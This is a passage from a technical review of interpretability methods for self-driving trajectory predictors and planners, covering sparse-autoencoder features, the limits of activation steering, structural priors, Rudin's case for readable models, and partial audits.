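The altered planner scored higher overall than the original, which scored 0.524 without the autoencoder. The altered planner chose more cautious paths and made less progress. Some of the improvement may not depend on these particular features, since a larger autoencoder raised the overall score to 0.552 with no features removed. Zeroing random sets of three features would be a better comparison. The correction also left the traffic-light shortcut unexplored, and Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three features represent.

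Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built their own planner, SMTS, for *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. It takes the front camera image, four seconds of the car's own motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It outputs 50 candidate paths through a kinematic layer and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. Their autoencoder had 384 features, with 24 active at a time.

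Many of the features fell into four groups that tended to be active together. These groups predicted the route instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy, even though the researchers had not used the instruction to form them. But the planner receives that instruction directly, in the same embedding that the autoencoder later reads, so the result mainly shows that the features still contain it. Two of the groups also separated slow from fast driving, but speed is available from the car's recorded motion.

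Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the features depend on the camera by combining 9,000 images with every instruction and two motion histories, one stationary and one at a steady speed. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 per cent. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and the car's own motion.

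They also used an image editor to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Then they raised the most responsive features by hand to see whether the planner braked more. Braking changed in the same direction as it had for the edited image in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.17, which accounts for only 3 per cent of the variation.

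Finally, they trained a small network to use the features to correct the planner's scores for its 50 candidates. This reduced the error of the selected path by 3.44 per cent, or roughly 5 cm. In one example, the corrected planner waited at a red light instead of accelerating into the junction. But using the original activations instead of the features reduced the error by 2.74 per cent, and training a new encoder of the same size reduced it by 2.86 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to correct the scores, and the sparse features added a little more. All the tests were open-loop, so it is unknown whether the correction would help a car on the road.

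Neither correction carries over easily to a predictor of other road users. Making a planner more cautious may make its car drive more safely, but making a predictor forecast more cautious driving by A doesn't make A's driver slow down. The forecast may then miss an aggressive manoeuvre that the automated car needs to prepare for.

### Why steering is not explaining

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of this kind of research, describes steering as a causal test for probes. If moving the activations along a direction consistently changes the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction influences it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes more narrowly that steering finds a way to control the behaviour. To claim that the model represents a concept, researchers must also show that it normally uses the direction for that concept, for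 example by testing whether the effect is specific and carries over to other data.

Consider a predictor whose activations for A include two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The first is 1 when P is at the kerb and 0 otherwise, but the decoder makes no use of it. The decoder forecasts braking of 2h₂ m/s², but h₂ is 0 in every ordinary scene. An engineer looking for a direction that both detects P and controls braking could settle on (1, 1):

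| Situation | h₁, h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Predicted braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 m/s² |
| P at the kerb | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 m/s² |
| No pedestrian, with (1, 1) added | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 m/s² |

The sum detects P perfectly, and adding the vector makes the predictor forecast braking, but P's real presence doesn't affect the forecast. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this kind of illusion can occur in language models. An intervention can activate a dormant pathway, so the output changes as if the feature had changed. In this example, copying all of A's activations from the scene with P would reveal the problem, because (1, 0) produces no braking.

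The activations (1, 1) never occur in ordinary driving here. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside the range a network produces by itself, which can be harmless or seriously misleading. Strong steering makes this more likely. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that effective steering vectors in two language models were much larger than natural changes in the activations, so it compared them with other vectors of the same length. In one model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 on a standardised scale, while four others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. The direction clearly mattered in that model, but the comparison didn't show that steering had recreated a natural state.

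Gagvani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of this gap in a driving model. For each of 270 features, they measured how the planned path varied with the feature in unaltered scenes and compared this with how the path changed when they raised the feature by hand.

| Property of the planned path | Features with effects in the same direction | Correlation between the two effects |
|---|---|---|
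| Final sideways position | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.29 |

For curvature, the natural relationship was a worse guide than guessing, which Gagvani and colleagues attribute partly to numerical sensitivity. Some disagreement is expected, because a feature can be active during braking without causing it. But a name based on typical scenes may then contradict one based on steering. Feature 137, which increased braking most reliably when steered, belongs to the group associated with fast, straight driving. In the scenes that activated this group most, the planner braked slightly less than average. Someone might therefore call the feature "fast driving" after looking only at those scenes, or "braking" after only steering it.

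A better way to test whether a predictor normally uses a feature is to take a scene in which the feature is already active and set it to the value it has without the relevant cause. For example, an engineer could switch off Motzkus and colleagues' left-turn feature in recordings of left turns and check whether the predictor stops forecasting them. If the forecasts stop, the predictor was relying on the feature in those scenes. If they continue, the engineer should also switch off the features that tend to be active with it, since any of them may be enough on its own, as with B and P.

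## The argument that structural priors give only partial insight

Engineers would have little reason to search a trained network's activations if they could tell from its structure how it makes forecasts. There is a simple argument that they can't:

1. A structural prior restricts which functions a network can compute.
2. Many different functions satisfy the restriction, and some of them give the same forecast for different reasons.
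3. Training selects one of these functions, but the prior is the same whichever one it selects.

Someone who knows only the prior knows what all the functions it permits have in common, but not which of them the network has learned.

### Two predictors with the same structure

Suppose two predictors have the same graph, with edges from B and P to A. Each chooses a goal for A, either "brake" or "keep speed", and passes an acceleration to the same kinematic layer. A is travelling at 10 m/s and B at 5 m/s, as in the opening scene, but A's driver has just begun to brake at 2 m/s². Let c be the speed at which A is closing on B, and d the rate at which A is already slowing. Both predictors compute the acceleration as

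a = −(w₁c + w₂d),

and choose "brake" if a is negative. After training, the reactive predictor has w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0, and the extrapolating predictor has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. With c = 5 and d = 2, both give −2 m/s² and put A at 9, 16 and 21 m. One predicts braking because of B, and the other because A was already slowing.

| Scene | Reactive predictor | Extrapolating predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A slowing, B at 5 m/s | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
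| A slowing, B at 10 m/s | 0 | −2 m/s² |
| A at steady speed, B at 5 m/s | −2 m/s² | 0 |

The last row matters most to a planner. A's driver hasn't reacted to B yet, and only the reactive predictor gives any warning.

Any weights with 5w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 produce the same forecast in the original scene, including w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.5. More recordings narrow the choice only if c and d vary independently. If the recorded drivers always slow at 0.4 times the closing speed, and have already started slowing when the forecast begins, all these weights fit equally well. Real networks have far more weights to determine, and Jost and colleagues' repeated training runs suggest that the problem occurs in practice, since training the same design on the same data produced networks that benefited from different neighbours.

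Structural priors differ in how much they leave to discover about a predictor. Constant-velocity extrapolation allows only one function, so it leaves nothing to discover. If designers remove agent A's past slowing from the input, the predictor cannot extrapolate from it. "Partial insight" can therefore mean a complete answer to a narrow question, such as whether the predictor extrapolates from A's slowing.

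### Which questions each prior answers

The table compares the priors with the four questions from the opening section. "Open" means that the prior alone gives no answer.

| Prior | Which outputs are possible? | Which inputs does the model use? | What does an inner variable mean? | Why this forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: selected tracks, map and features | Mostly open | None of the excluded ones; the rest is open | Known for hand-made features | Excludes some reasons |
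| Interaction: graph, attention, forces | Mostly open | Shows possible routes, not their use | Known for force terms | Open, except for the size of each force |
| Intermediate: goal, manoeuvre, stored path | Limited if the path has to follow the choice | Open | Known if the decoder is fixed | Open, unless a readable formula makes the choice |
| Motion: kinematic layer | Limited if the controls are | Open | Known for the controls | Open |
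| Loss: penalty for breaking a rule | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Combining priors answers more of the questions but still leaves the last column almost empty. The two predictors above both have an interaction prior, an intermediate goal and a motion layer, but they still differ in that column. Some of the other entries also need testing in practice, because attention weights may not reflect influence and a named goal can carry information that its name doesn't describe.

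Okanovic and colleagues rate many of these methods in their review, and most of their ratings agree with the table. They consider social pooling explainable only in a very limited way, because a reader may see that an interaction exists and how strong it is but not be able to explain the interaction itself. They find graphs less readable once the network learns the node and edge features, since nobody knows what the later operations combine. They think soft constraints in the loss add some explainability but don't make a model fully explainable. They rate motion models embedded in the network as strongly explainable.

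The review seems too generous about hard constraints. Contrasting them with soft constraints implies that hard ones make a model fully explainable, yet the reactive and extrapolating predictors could obey the same hard limits. A kinematic layer also doesn't show which factors influenced a decision, and the review's own definition requires an explanation to give them.

Okanovic and colleagues also suggest that replacing an unexplainable module with an explainable one makes the whole model more explainable. How much it helps depends on which module the designers replace. Neumeier and colleagues, who claim only partial interpretability for their motorway model, used fixed equations for the motion because a car's movement is easy to describe once its driver's intention is known. They left the intention to a network because they thought it hardly possible to write a general rule for it. Separate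 LSTMs process the target vehicle and eight neighbouring positions, and another network compresses the results into the three readable numbers. The model is therefore readable in the part of the task that people already understood, but the reason it predicts a given intention remains hidden in the encoder.

### The case for models that are readable throughout

An obvious response is to make the remaining parts readable too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand as they are, instead of black boxes with explanations added later. She calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features.

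Her main examples come from outside driving. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, uses more than 130 factors to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, correcting the data and training again brought much larger improvements.

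That second example matters for trajectory prediction, where researchers usually compare models on fixed benchmarks and so miss this benefit. There are hints of it in the field. Ghoul and colleagues noticed an implausible preference for crowded directions because they could read a weight in their formula, and Baden's motion limits exposed impossible accelerations in Argoverse 2.

Like the argument against structural priors, Rudin's technical argument starts from the observation that finite data usually leave many models with nearly the best accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one readable model. So the abundance of functions that makes a prior uninformative is also a reason to expect a good readable alternative. Rudin concedes that this alternative may be hard to find, and her argument makes its existence likely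 but doesn't prove it.

She also describes readability as a spectrum, from fully transparent models to those with light constraints on their form. A network with a kinematic layer would be near the lightly constrained end. For images, she recommends networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples and compute the answer from the weighted similarities. Such a network still learns what counts as similar, but its answer must depend on the examples, whereas the decoder of Vivekanandan and colleagues can depart from the stored path it retrieved.

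### Predictors that people can read

A fair test of Rudin's position needs predictors without a hidden network, such as probabilistic graphical models. These represent a situation as named variables, such as a manoeuvre and a speed, linked by explicit probabilities. Okanovic and colleagues consider them highly explainable by construction, but note that they have lost popularity to newer methods that predict much better.

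Decision trees came closer to networks in a small test. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) predicted which exit a car would take at three German junctions and a roundabout. Its trees check quantities such as the car's lane, its acceleration and the speed of the vehicle in front, with at most seven checks on any path through a tree. Each tree scores how well the observations fit one goal, and the method multiplies this score by how common the goal is. Suppose 70 per cent of cars go straight on and 30 per cent turn left, and the trees give scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.14 and 0.27, so the probability of a left turn is 0.27 / (0.14 + 0.27) ≈ 0.66, and a person can trace every part of this calculation.

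An LSTM was the most accurate method overall. The trees were about as accurate in two of the four places and slightly less accurate in the other two, perhaps because the LSTM used information in the raw tracks that the hand-made features left out.

The trees also allow proofs. Brewitt and colleagues translated them into logic and used a solver to check claims such as "if the car is in the correct lane for a goal, that goal's probability exceeds a threshold". The solver searches all possible feature values for a counterexample. The claim is proven if none exists; otherwise, an engineer can study the counterexample. Such a proof goes well beyond a limit on outputs because it covers how the model responds to its inputs. If a similar tree predicted braking, a person could check whether it tested B's speed or A's own slowing.

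However, GRIT predicts goals rather than paths, and its listed features don't include pedestrians. Brewitt and colleagues marked the goal locations by hand and trained separate trees for them, so each new junction requires more work.

In *TrajEvo*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025) produced readable predictors that do output paths, though only for pedestrians. Starting from rules such as constant velocity, a language model writes short Python programs, then combines and modifies the better ones over many rounds. The finished program runs without the language model. The table gives errors for the best of 20 forecasts. Constant velocity needs no training. The researchers developed or trained the other methods on ETH and UCY scenes and used the Stanford Drone Dataset only for testing.

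| Method | ETH/UCY, average / final error (m) | Stanford Drone, average / final error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.52 / 1.15 | 18.82 / 37.95 |
| TrajEvo | 0.35 / 0.70 | 12.59 / 23.99 |
| EigenTrajectory, a neural network | 0.21 / 0.34 | 14.55 / 25.71 |

The readable program's final error was about twice the network's on familiar kinds of recordings, but the program did better on the unfamiliar dataset. Zhao and colleagues claim an improvement of over 20 per cent there, but their results show an improvement over EigenTrajectory of only 13 per cent in average error and 7 per cent in final error. Even so, the result counts against the view in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that rule-based models generalize poorly, at least when a search over many programs replaces hand-tuning.

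In the program for one of the scenes, ten of the 20 forecasts continue the pedestrian's recent velocity with some noise, five add a rotation, three steer away from neighbours' recent paths, and two assume that the pedestrian slows down sharply. Because the program is fully readable, a reader can see that only three forecasts take neighbours into account. Makansi and colleagues needed a separate study to find out how little neighbours affected the forecasts of neural predictors.

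### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Okanovic and colleagues assume a natural trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and Vivekanandan and colleagues write that motion forecasting often requires one. Rudin denies only that this trade-off is necessary. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the accuracy lost by adding a readable part from the accuracy lost by making the whole model readable.

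Adding a structural prior does not always reduce accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) reports an average error of 4.15 m for a single forecast with traffic-rule priors and 4.22 m without them. Using only the drivable-area rule gave 4.25 m, slightly worse than using no rules. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) adds traffic regulations, written in probabilistic logic, to existing black-box predictors and reports consistent improvements on Argoverse 2. Kinematic layers, however, made forecasts less accurate in Baden's comparison, so the effect on accuracy depends on the prior and how designers add it.

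Such results don't refute a trade-off for fully readable models, because most of the network is unchanged. *SAM-LLM* (2025) is an extreme example. It describes lane changes with physically meaningful parameters and identifies the driver's intention correctly in 98.7 per cent of cases, but a language model with seven billion weights produces those parameters. A person can use them to check whether a predicted lane change lasts a plausible time, such as four seconds, but not to learn why the model predicted it.

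Among complete models, interpretable ones are currently less accurate than neural networks. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that deep learning dominates the large benchmarks, and neither GRIT's nor TrajEvo's developers tested on Argoverse 2 or Waymo's recordings. But this gap doesn't prove that accuracy requires opacity, since researchers have put far more effort into networks. Whether an interpretable model is accurate enough also depends on how much error is acceptable. On ETH and UCY, TrajEvo's programs meet a limit of 0.40 m but not one of 0.25 m.

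Finet and colleagues hope that hybrid models will eventually combine flexible learning with guarantees. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) measures how much of a hybrid's output comes from its readable part in a related task, scoring how risky a path is. Its hybrid combines a readable formula with a learned correction, and the formula's median share of the score was 74 per cent on one dataset and 85 per cent on another. Even when the formula's share is large, the correction can change which path is ranked safer. If the formula gives two paths risks of 1.0 and 1.1, a learned correction of 0.2 is enough to reverse their order, and nobody can read the reason for the reversal.

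### Audits are partial too

Rudin also argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary. This is a good objection to explanations that imitate a network with a simpler model. It doesn't apply in the same way to deleting B and rerunning the predictor, since the result is the predictor's own output. That audit is still incomplete, because many functions agree on any limited set of tested scenes. The argument about priors therefore applies to audits as well.

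The reactive and extrapolating predictors show how much depends on an auditor's choices. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether each forecast depends on A's history and replaces that history with a different track:

| Replacement for A's history | Reactive predictor | Extrapolating predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| A standing still | +2 m/s² | 0 |
| A at a steady 10 m/s | −2 m/s² | 0 |

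With the stationary track, both forecasts change, because A's speed is also part of the closing speed. The engineer would correctly conclude that both predictors use A's history, but would need the steady track to tell them apart. Labels can also hide the difference, because if people mark only B as relevant and the engineer deletes everyone else, neither forecast changes.

The choice of test also affects comparisons of real models. In the four experiments of *STEP* (2025), a platform for evaluating predictors, no model consistently beat the others, even on a single measure. Wayformer generally did well when its inputs were varied and gave similar results from different random starting points, but it performed very badly on perturbed data. ADAPT was much more robust to the perturbations. FJMP had large path errors at roundabouts but was the best at predicting behaviour such as whether a driver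 would accept a gap in traffic.

Even an accurate audit may not explain why a model produced one output rather than another. Rudin shows two maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither explains why the classifier labelled the image a husky rather than a flute. An attribution map that highlights B for the braking mode has the same weakness if the map for the constant-speed mode highlights B just as strongly. Researchers should therefore publish both maps.

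Priors and audits are incomplete in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. Engineers can answer only a few questions from a hard constraint, though those answers hold in every scene. They can investigate almost any question by experiment, but only in the scenes they test. In the two-predictor example, the structure leaves two unknown weights. One test with A at a steady speed gives w₁, and another with B at A's speed gives w₂. The engineer then knows the acceleration either predictor will compute in every scene. Without the formula, the same two tests would show only what happens in those two scenes.
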